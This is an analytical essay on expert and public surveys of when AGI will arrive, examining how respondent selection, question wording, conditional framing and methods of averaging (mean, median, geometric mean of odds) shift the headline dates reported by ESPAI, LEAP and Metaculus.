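Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, are probably underrepresented in ESPAI. According to Portfolio, the ESPAI team explained that these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its list of names. Other expert studies have the same problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, only nine of whom came from frontier companies.

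Staff at these companies seem to expect faster progress than most people do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults in the United States and staff at Anthropic, which published the study. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

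*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers some evidence of how company researchers differ from academic ones, which a comparison with the public can't show. It draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI doing AI research would lead to explosive growth. Because the interviews covered so few people, chosen for their prominence, they suggest the direction of the difference but not its size in years.

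Adding the missing company staff might change a headline median only a little. Suppose company staff make up 4% of a sample and should make up 10%, and that everyone added gives a date earlier than the current median. The pollster would have to add about seven people for each 100 existing respondents. Even if their dates were extremely early, the new median would be the date that used to be at the 47th percentile. The absence of company staff matters more if the aim is to learn what people with access to unreleased models think.

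### Forecasters and the public

Some surveys recruit people for their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both superforecasters and experts on its LEAP panel. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

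The panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The groups' near-term forecasts were similar. The median forecast for the length of task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. Small differences in the expected rate of progress, or in how long people think it will last, can lead to differences of years in forecasts for harder milestones.

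Metaculus is a public forecasting site where anyone can make predictions. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The weaker system has to pass tests that include a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one also has to do things such as assemble a model car.

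| Who answered | When | What they were dating | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| Summit guests | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| Authors of AI papers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
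| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals in mainly non-physical occupations, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | As above | 2050 |

The milestones differ too much for the gaps between rows to measure disagreement, but their difficulty can't explain the whole order. HLMI covers physical work and LEAP's AGI mostly does not, so one would expect HLMI to come later. Yet the ESPAI respondents, who answered more than a year before the LEAP panel, gave the earlier date. Differences in the people, the wording or the method of combining answers must account for the reversal.

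The Summit guests' forecast is near the early end of the table, and Metaculus users gave a similar year for the stronger of their two milestones. Metaculus users didn't need an invitation from anyone in AI safety, but they also chose to take part, and people who forecast AGI in their spare time may have read the same material as the AI safety community and share its assumptions.

### When only the mix changes

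An invented example shows how much the mix of respondents alone can change a poll's result. In it, every respondent gives a median date for AGI, defined as in Ana's forecast. Company staff give dates spread evenly from 2027 to 2035, so their median is 2031. Non-profit staff give dates spread evenly from 2029 to 2041, with a median of 2035. Academics' dates range from 2035 to 2065, with a median of 2050. Three pollsters each collect 100 answers.

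| Where the pollster looks | Company staff | Non-profit staff | Academics | Headline median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their partners | 60 | 15 | 25 | 2033 |
| An invitation-only summit | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2035 |
| Authors of conference papers | 5 | 20 | 75 | 2045 |

At the summit, 50 of the 100 people give a date of 2035 or earlier: all 20 company staff and half of the 60 non-profit staff. Only 15 of the conference authors do. Their count reaches 50 at 2045, when it includes all the company and non-profit staff and a third of the academics.

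The headline estimate differs by twelve years between the first and third pollsters, although each group's opinions are the same in all three polls. If one organiser polled conference authors one year and summit guests the next, timelines would appear to have shortened by ten years.

A pollster who knows which group each person belongs to can easily reweight the answers. Giving the three groups equal weight, for example, produces a median of 2035. Choosing the weights is harder, because head counts, influence and knowledge of the subject would each give different weights, and there is no membership list to settle the choice. A pollster can leave the choice of weights to readers by publishing each group's median and size.

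## How the wording of a question moves the date

Reweighting can correct for who answered a survey but not for what it asked. AI Impacts often gave different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents, so its data are useful for measuring the effect of wording. If two such subsets give very different dates, the choice of respondents can't be the reason.

### Every task or every occupation

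ESPAI has two questions about human-level AI. One is about HLMI, which covers every task. The other is about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption.

Respondents in every wave put FAOL decades later than HLMI, though it should arrive before HLMI or soon after it. If a surgeon's job is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do that job, and the same is true of every other job.

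| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three waves come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the dates for the last wave come from Portfolio.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates widens as the probability rises. In 2023, respondents as a group gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and, using the original team's method, found an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110 and of FAOL by 2843, a gap of 733 years.

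The survey team doesn't know what causes the gap, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests some possible causes, including a difference in the instructions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for a world war or some other collapse.

Suppose both groups held the same views, except that the FAOL group allowed for a disruption that would end progress for good. The HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, when the FAOL curve is at roughly 50%. To produce that difference, the FAOL group would need to give such a disruption a 37.5% chance, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. That seems too high for the instruction to explain the whole gap. A 20% chance would still move the 50% date from 2047 to about 2073, if the HLMI curve is roughly straight between 2047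 and 2110.

The order of the questions may matter too. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate a date for it. Someone who has just given 2100 for trauma therapists, for example, can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI question did not ask respondents to think of the hardest task, so they may have pictured typical ones.

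People may also think of a job as more than its tasks. A head teacher writes timetables and chairs meetings, but also has to notice problems nobody has described and take responsibility for a school over many years. A respondent could believe that machines will soon do each listed task and still doubt that they could run the school. This respondent would be reading "every task" more narrowly than the definition does, since noticing problems is, strictly, a task too.

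The survey team also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they entered it, then extended that rate into the future to estimate how many years remained. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI in 2023 and far from the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is better, because the projection covers one field at a time, and all fields would reach human level only when the slowest one did. The projection also ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

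Adamczewski found evidence that the HLMI result (2047) has been reported far more widely than the FAOL result (2116), although the survey team gave both equal prominence. Readers of news reports will therefore mostly have seen the earlier date, and may not know that the same survey also produced the later one.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

A pollster can ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing, or for the chance that it exists by a certain year. Survey researchers call the first a fixed-probabilities question and the second a fixed-years question. Someone with a complete curve like Ana's could read either answer off it.

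ESPAI randomly gave each participant one form for the whole survey. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting or pooling:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
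| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Respondents who had to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years, or about 2043. The others were asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years. If they had held the same views as the first group, their median for 20 years would have been at least 50%. It was 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years, or about 2063. The two wordings therefore gave dates 20 years apart for the same population of researchers.

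The difference remains in the combined curves, which reach 50% after 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years for the fixed-years group, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts would have published a date of 2040 if it had used only the first form of the question, and 2057 if it had used only the second. It published 2047 by combining the two.

The same effect appears for milestones that are much easier to picture than HLMI. When asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among respondents asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year.

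The gap between tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) appears in both halves of the table, so the form of the question doesn't explain it. Among people naming years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people giving probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Together, the two effects are so large that a journalist could use the 2023 survey to report that researchers see either even odds of human-level AI by 2043 or a 10% chance of it by 2073.

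It isn't clear why naming a year leads to earlier dates. People may choose a modest percentage when an event seems dramatic and a round number like 20 when they have to give a length of time. The fixed-probabilities form is also hard for people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive, because it makes them name a year for a 90% chance. Some entered huge numbers, and the mean answer for 90% was about 457,000 years. But these answers can't explain a difference between medians, because they would be above the median whatever their exact size.

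Neither form is known to be more accurate. A random split shows that the wording changed the answers, but not which answers are closer to the truth. Nobody can score forecasts of HLMI until it arrives or the forecast dates pass. ESPAI also used both forms for nearer milestones, such as a robot that folds laundry, so researchers can compare the forms as those dates pass, but the form that is more accurate for laundry might not be more accurate for HLMI.

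Question wording distorts comparisons over time less, provided each survey wave uses the same mix of question forms. In 2022, the combined forecast for HLMI was 37 years away. A year later, even the group with the later dates put it only 34 years away, so respondents' forecasts did become earlier, whatever the right date is.

The Summit on Existential Security used a fixed-probabilities question, the form that gave earlier dates in ESPAI. The median answer was 2033, seven years away. If the other form doubled the wait, as it did among the AI researchers, the Summit's median would be 2040. The effect could well be smaller for people who have spent years thinking about their timelines, but the Summit asked only one version, so we can't measure the effect from its results.

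### What AI has to be able to do

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it includes physical work. The Summit's definition did, and some guests said this made their dates later. One of them put the difference at one to three years, so a date of 2033 would become 2030 to 2032 if the definition covered only desk work. This is one person's guess about how they would have answered, so it is weaker evidence than randomly splitting respondents between two wordings. The difference is also small compared with the twenty-year gap between answers to the two forms of the HLMI question.

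The Forecasting Research Institute left physical work out of the definition for its 2026 LEAP survey, but set other strict conditions. To count as beating a 90th-percentile professional, the AI has to do better on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It also has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote to the same results describes the AI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

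The cost limit alone can move the date by years. HLMI must be cheaper than human workers, while LEAP's AGI can cost up to five times as much. If the cost of running a capable AI halves every year, it takes about 2.3 years to fall from five times the human cost to the human cost. If it halves every three years, it takes about seven. LEAP's definition is also more lenient than HLMI on physical work, but stricter on quality and availability.

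The word "every" can move the date more than other differences in wording, because the answer then depends on the hardest job. A forecaster who expects machines to be able to do nine of ten occupations by 2035, but the tenth only by 2070, would answer 2035 to a question about 90% of occupations and 2070 to a question about all of them.

Looser definitions can make AGI seem to have arrived already. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not learned in training. 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% within three to five years. The median therefore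 falls between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before ESPAI's latest date for HLMI. The definition probably explains some of the difference, but the choice of respondents and the nearly two years of AI progress between the surveys may also contribute.

Both ESPAI questions ask only whether machines could replace workers, though many people who read about "automation" picture machines actually replacing them. In its questions about single tasks, the survey goes further and counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wants to.

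In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's median date for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within three years of that point, and a 50% chance within ten. Adding the two medians puts adoption at roughly 2044, even though the adoption milestone covers only half of the jobs. To estimate the delay, Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster because it has done so up to now by nearly every measure.

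Even specialists confuse capability with deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, states that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although ESPAI's wording rules out a deployment requirement. Respondents in the middle of a long survey could make the same mistake. But misreading alone is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between HLMI and FAOL, which was 69 years in 2023. A deployment delay of twenty years, as long as the personal computer's, would account for less than a third of it.

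### Conditions and the panel's verdict

Some questions ask when an event will happen, assuming that it does. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

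A reader might easily take 2050 to be the year by which the experts see even odds of AGI. To find their overall chance for each year, one has to multiply by the 80% chance that it happens this century at all:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. Dropping the condition therefore makes the median date roughly seven years later, even though the experts' views are the same.

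This calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians from two different questions. It gives the group's exact median if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, with those most confident of AGI this century also expecting it soonest. Otherwise it can be far off. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 40%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 60%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 24%, 16% and 45%, with a median of 24%.

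A conditional question can also produce an early date from someone who thinks AGI is unlikely. A panellist might see only a 10% chance of AGI this century, but think that if it came at all, it would have to come from the present burst of investment. That panellist could answer 2035, which would look like a short timeline if it were quoted without the condition that AGI arrives.

ESPAI's assumption that science continues without major disruption also moves dates earlier, because it excludes futures in which a catastrophe stops the research. The AI Futures Project now assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible, which also excludes deliberate slowdowns. A forecaster who expects governments to halt AI development in 2028 could give an early date under that assumption and a very late one without it.

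LEAP's question is further complicated because its event is a majority of panellists agreeing that AGI exists. That could happen years after AGI arrives, or before it does. In the Cybernews poll, about a fifth of researchers thought AGI already existed and most of the others thought it didn't, although they were all judging the same AI systems. A panel so divided would reach a majority only after enough of the doubters changed their minds.

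The institute itself misread the answers to a similar question in 2025. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that point, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this predicted share of votes as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can be very different, since an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

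The same beliefs can lead to different answers to this question. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%. The most likely share is 15%, because she thinks progress will probably not be rapid. She could reasonably write either number, or she could misread the question and write 20%, her probability of rapid progress. The institute scored answers by squared error, which favours the average, but few people would work that out during a survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misunderstood the question.

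Critics who raised the problem online also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots making coffee in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to treat "slow" as the best match. A member of the LEAP team replied that panellists could understand "best match" and that some thought the slow scenario had already come true.

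The team defended asking about the panel's future votes. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came to pass, but the institute can count the votes and score the forecasts against them. The team also said that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and that this question had little effect on them. It still corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. That sentence is now accurate, but the correction can't give readers the probability they wanted or show how many panellists answered a different question from the one asked.

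### Biased opinions or no opinion

If AI researchers already have opinions about when HLMI will arrive, the wording of a question distorts their answers, and a better survey could measure those opinions more accurately. If they make up a date when surveyed, there may be no existing opinion to measure. Averaging the answers to the two forms of a question makes sense in the first case, but the average is right only if the forms shift answers equally far in opposite directions. In the second case, the average mostly reflects the survey's design.

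In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi leans towards the view that respondents haven't thought their answers through. Taken literally, the 2023 answers imply that some occupations will remain unautomated for several generations after machines can do everything better than people. He doubts that researchers really expect this, and suggests that they are "choosing not to think about this too hard" and assuming that life will go on at its normal pace.

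Changes between waves give him some support. From 2016 to 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later, which is odd if both reflect one belief about human-level AI. From 2022 to 2023, HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48, but the dates for the 32 specific tasks that both waves covered moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers seem to have steadier views about when AI will do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, than about when it will do every task or job.

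Despite these wording effects, the answers have moved in a consistent direction. In 2023, the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier after a year of conspicuous progress, and the changes were statistically significant among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions. Both moved earlier again in 2024. This suggests that researchers have a general sense of whether human-level AI is getting closer, even if they can't give a reliable year for it. But they could also have formed that sense on the spot from recent news, which would produce the same pattern.

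Wording can matter even more for questions about other remote events. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. A LEAP researcher argued that this mainly shows how hard it is to measure beliefs about very small probabilities. Most estimates for AGI are not that small, so wording is unlikely to change them as much.

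ESPAI can't show whether individuals would contradict themselves, because each participant saw only one form of the question. A pollster could ask the same people both forms a few weeks apart and then show them any contradictions. People with a real opinion should be able to say which answer they stand by, and should give the same answer again later.

The Summit organisers could run a simpler test on the AI safety community by asking a group similar to their guests only one question, "How likely is AGI by 2033?" Half of the guests gave 2033 or earlier as the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely. If that reflects a settled view, about half of the new group should answer 50% or more.

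## How many answers become one date

If the organisers ran that test, they would have a few dozen probabilities for 2033 to summarise. They could count the people who answered 50% or more, or they could report the mean, which might be well below 50% even if most people had answered 60%. Pollsters who ask about several years or probabilities have more of these choices to make, and each choice can change the headline date even if the answers stay the same.

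### From three answers to a curve

For each timing question, an ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, matching the medians from the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey. To estimate her probability for other years, the survey team fits a gamma curve to these three points, a smooth rising curve with two adjustable numbers, shape and scale. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years, the curve reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53, close to her answers.

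The team then takes the mean of everyone's curves at each year and finds the year in which this mean reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047 for HLMI.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes how the team cleaned the answers before fitting anything. Some people wrote a calendar year such as 2033 where the form asked for a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. The team removed the answers of another 196 people whose probabilities fell as the years went on, because a cumulative probability can't fall. A few people wrote "never" or "infinity", and the team entered 100,000,000 years for them.

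A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000. The team had minimised the squared error in the probabilities, which counts a five-point miss the same at 50% as at 99%. Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

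Curve-fitting also fills in probabilities for years that respondents weren't asked about. People in the fixed-years half of the survey gave their chances of FAOL 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves after 2073 are extrapolation, yet the published 50% date for FAOL is 2116. A gamma curve also always climbs to 100% eventually, so a respondent who sees a lasting 20% chance that FAOL never happens is given a curve on which it happens very late.

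### Ways to combine people

Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that AGI will exist by the end of year t, and Tᵢ(p) is the year in which that probability reaches p. An analyst can combine n people's probabilities for each year, Fᵢ(t), or their years for each probability, Tᵢ(p).

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n |
| Median of probabilities | F(t) = middle value of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t) |
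| Geometric mean of odds | O(t) = [O₁(t) × … × Oₙ(t)]^(1/n), where Oᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(t) / [1 − Fᵢ(t)]; then F(t) = O(t) / [1 + O(t)] |
| Mean of years | T(p) = [T₁(p) + … + Tₙ(p)] / n |
| Median of years | T(p) = middle value of T₁(p), …, Tₙ(p) |

The mean of years fails because answers have no upper limit, so a few people can dominate it, as they did in the LessWrong census. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was 784,000 years and the median was 70. About 390 people answered that version of the FAOL question, so each "never", entered as 100,000,000 years, would add about 260,000 years to the mean, and three would account for nearly all of it. Those three people would have little effect on a mean of probabilities, because their curves stay low for centuries whether "never" is entered as 100,000 years or 100,000,000.

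The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to extreme probabilities than the arithmetic mean does. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. In Adamczewski's example, two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to the equivalent of 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person has good reasons for saying 0.1%, and a drawback if they are just overconfident.

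The method doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and any product that includes zero is zero, so if 99 people say 50% and one says 0%, the group's forecast is 0%. An answer of 100% means infinite odds, so a single one makes the forecast 100%. If a group has both answers, the result is undefined. Many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use the method without changing it.

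An analyst can replace extreme answers with a less extreme limit, but the choice of limit can change the result a lot. If five people say 50% and five say 0%, replacing 0% with 1% gives a group forecast of 9% under the geometric mean of odds, and replacing it with 0.1% gives 3%. For HLMI and FAOL, Adamczewski found that limiting answers to between about 10% and 90% made the geometric mean of odds roughly match the ordinary mean. He considered that limit too severe, since half of the respondents had answered questions specifically about 10% and 90%.

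The remaining method, the median, gives the same curve whether the analyst applies it to probabilities or to years. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had no proof. A short proof works for an odd number of people with steadily rising curves. The median probability for 2040 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the people give at least 50% by 2040. Those are the people whose own 50% dates are 2040 or earlier, so the group's median 50% date is also 2040 or earlier. With an even number of people, averaging the two middle answers can make the two curves differ.

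### Ten people and two dates

Suppose ten people give their probability of AGI by the end of 2035. Six say 70% and four say 5%. The mean is (6 × 70 + 4 × 5) / 10 = 44%. The median is 70%, because the fifth and sixth answers in order are both 70%. The group's 50% date therefore falls after 2035 by the mean and before it by the median. (The geometric mean of odds gives 34%, which also puts the date after 2035.)

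The gap between the dates depends on how fast the probabilities rise. Suppose that around 2035 each of the six gains five percentage points a year and each of the four gains one. The median curve follows the six and reaches 50% at the end of 2031. The mean curve gains 3.4 points a year and reaches 50% during 2037.

The median would be 70% whether the four doubters said 0% or 69%. But if two of the six who said 70% changed their answer to 5%, the median would fall to 5%, while the mean would fall only from 44% to 31%. Reporting the original mean as "the group gives AGI a 44% chance by 2035" would also be misleading, because nobody in the group gave an answer close to 44%.

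### How much of the spread is disagreement

Taking the median also removes most of the disagreement from the combined forecast. Suppose five people are each certain of a different date for AGI: 2028, 2032, 2036, 2045 and 2060. Their mean curve rises by 20 percentage points in each of those years, like the forecast of one very uncertain person. Their median curve jumps from 0% to 100% in 2036, like the forecast of someone certain of that date. For every ESPAI question that Adamczewski compared, the median produced a more concentrated forecast than the mean.

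The mean curve keeps both uncertainty and disagreement. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances (uncertainty) plus the variance of their mean dates (disagreement). In the earlier example of three forecasters, disagreement made up less than 3% of the total. If their mean dates were instead 2030, 2040 and 2065, and each forecaster had a standard deviation of 10 years, uncertainty would be 100 and disagreement about 217, or 68% of the total.

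The calculation fails for forecasts that leave room for "never". Replacing "never" with a distant year doesn't help much, because the result then depends heavily on the year chosen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to dates centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and a 10% chance to "never". If "never" counts as the year 2200, her overall standard deviation is 50 years. If it counts as 3000, her overall standard deviation is 288 years.

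An analyst can avoid this problem by splitting the variance of a yes-or-no event, such as AGI existing by the end of 2035. An event with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). For the group of ten, the mean probability is 0.44, so the total variance is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.246. The average of the ten individual variances is 0.145. The variance of the ten probabilities, which measures disagreement, is 0.101, or 41% of the total. This figure applies only to 2035, and an analyst would have to repeat the calculation to measure disagreement about other years.

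### The 2023 survey, analysed again

When Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers, he changed four things. Besides using more flexible curves, he took the median instead of the mean, pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers as two wordings of one question, and showed the range of individual forecasts around the combined one. He compared his result with the curves from the survey team's method:

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
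|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The survey team's paper gives 2116 for a 50% chance of FAOL, and Adamczewski quotes that date elsewhere in his analysis without explaining why his table has 2110.

Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers appears to account for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. The mean of the two published curves is roughly 34% in 2047 and 65% in 2110 (80% for HLMI and about 50% for FAOL). It would therefore cross 50% in the 2070s, close to Adamczewski's median. He gave the two questions equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers. Otherwise, the 1,714 people asked about HLMI would have outnumbered the 774 asked about FAOL, and the pooled date would have been earlier.

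Choosing the median matters more towards the ends of the curve. By the same rough interpolation, the mean of the two published curves reaches 20% in about 2037, eleven years before Adamczewski's pooled median does, and reaches 80% sometime between 2110 and 2843.

The individual FAOL curves show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves are at very low probabilities and a few are at high ones, which raise the mean without affecting the median. By 2500 most curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority are far below that and lower the mean. If a quarter of the curves are under 20%, the mean can't reach 80% even if all the others are at 100%.

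In between, for 2080 and 2100, the FAOL forecasts have two peaks, one near 0% and one near 100%. As in the ten-person group, a small change in the size of each camp could move the median a long way. The HLMI forecasts never split so sharply.

Adamczewski rated the median's numerical impact as high but his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low". He chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether it is applied to probabilities or to years. He was moderately confident about pooling and highly confident about the flexible curves, which made almost no difference. The change from 2843 to 2103 makes full automation by the early twenty-second century look much more certain, but it depends heavily on using the median, the choice he trusted least.

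AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* called the reanalysis an improvement on the earlier analysis and pointed readers to the open-source code, which anyone can use to try other settings. But the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, kept the gamma curves and the mean, and still reports HLMI and FAOL separately.

One argument for reporting the HLMI and FAOL results separately is that nobody knows why the answers differ so much, and a single date hides the problem. Adamczewski replied that readers will remember only one date anyway, and that giving them two lets them pick the one they like. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but if each of the six had been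 equally likely to give either date, the chance of all six giving HLMI would have been 1 in 64.

### The median of what?

Even writers who give both results can misdescribe them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes the FAOL date but gives 2047 as the survey's "median" for HLMI. A reader could easily take that for the median researcher's date, but it is the year in which the mean of all the curves crosses 50%.

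Other surveys report the median respondent's answer. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for each group on its LEAP panel. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an older expert poll, in which the median dates were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence and 2075 for a 90% chance. High-level machine intelligence there meant AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

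Among the 2023 ESPAI respondents who named years, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, or 2073. That is only two years from the earlier survey's 90% date, measured in the same way, even though ESPAI's milestone is harder. ESPAI's published HLMI curve doesn't reach even 80% until 2110, so comparing it with the earlier survey's 90% date could suggest that experts had become much less sure of seeing such AI this century. That apparent loss of confidence comes largely from ESPAI's use of the mean and its inclusion of people who answered the fixed-years form.

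### A precise mean of scattered opinions

The narrow band around the mean curve in the ESPAI charts is a bootstrap confidence interval. To produce it, the survey team repeatedly draws random samples from its respondents, recalculates the mean for each sample and marks the range that contains 95% of the results. The band shows how precisely the team has measured the mean, not how closely the respondents agree.

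The band narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. Suppose the respondents' probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. With 461 respondents, the number who answered the HLMI question in 2022, the band extends about 3.2 points either side of the mean. With 1,714 respondents, the number in 2023, it extends about 1.7 points. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* warns in its chart caption against mistaking the narrower band for converging opinion.

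The range of opinion is far wider. In Adamczewski's pooled analysis, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of full automation ran from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He drew the middle half because a band containing 95% of individual curves would have covered almost the entire chart. Some of that range comes from the wording effects rather than from disagreement, since he pooled answers to different forms of the question.

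Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. The survey team asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Yet among people who were asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years and gave an answer, about 15% gave a probability of 4% or less, and another 15% gave 75% or more.

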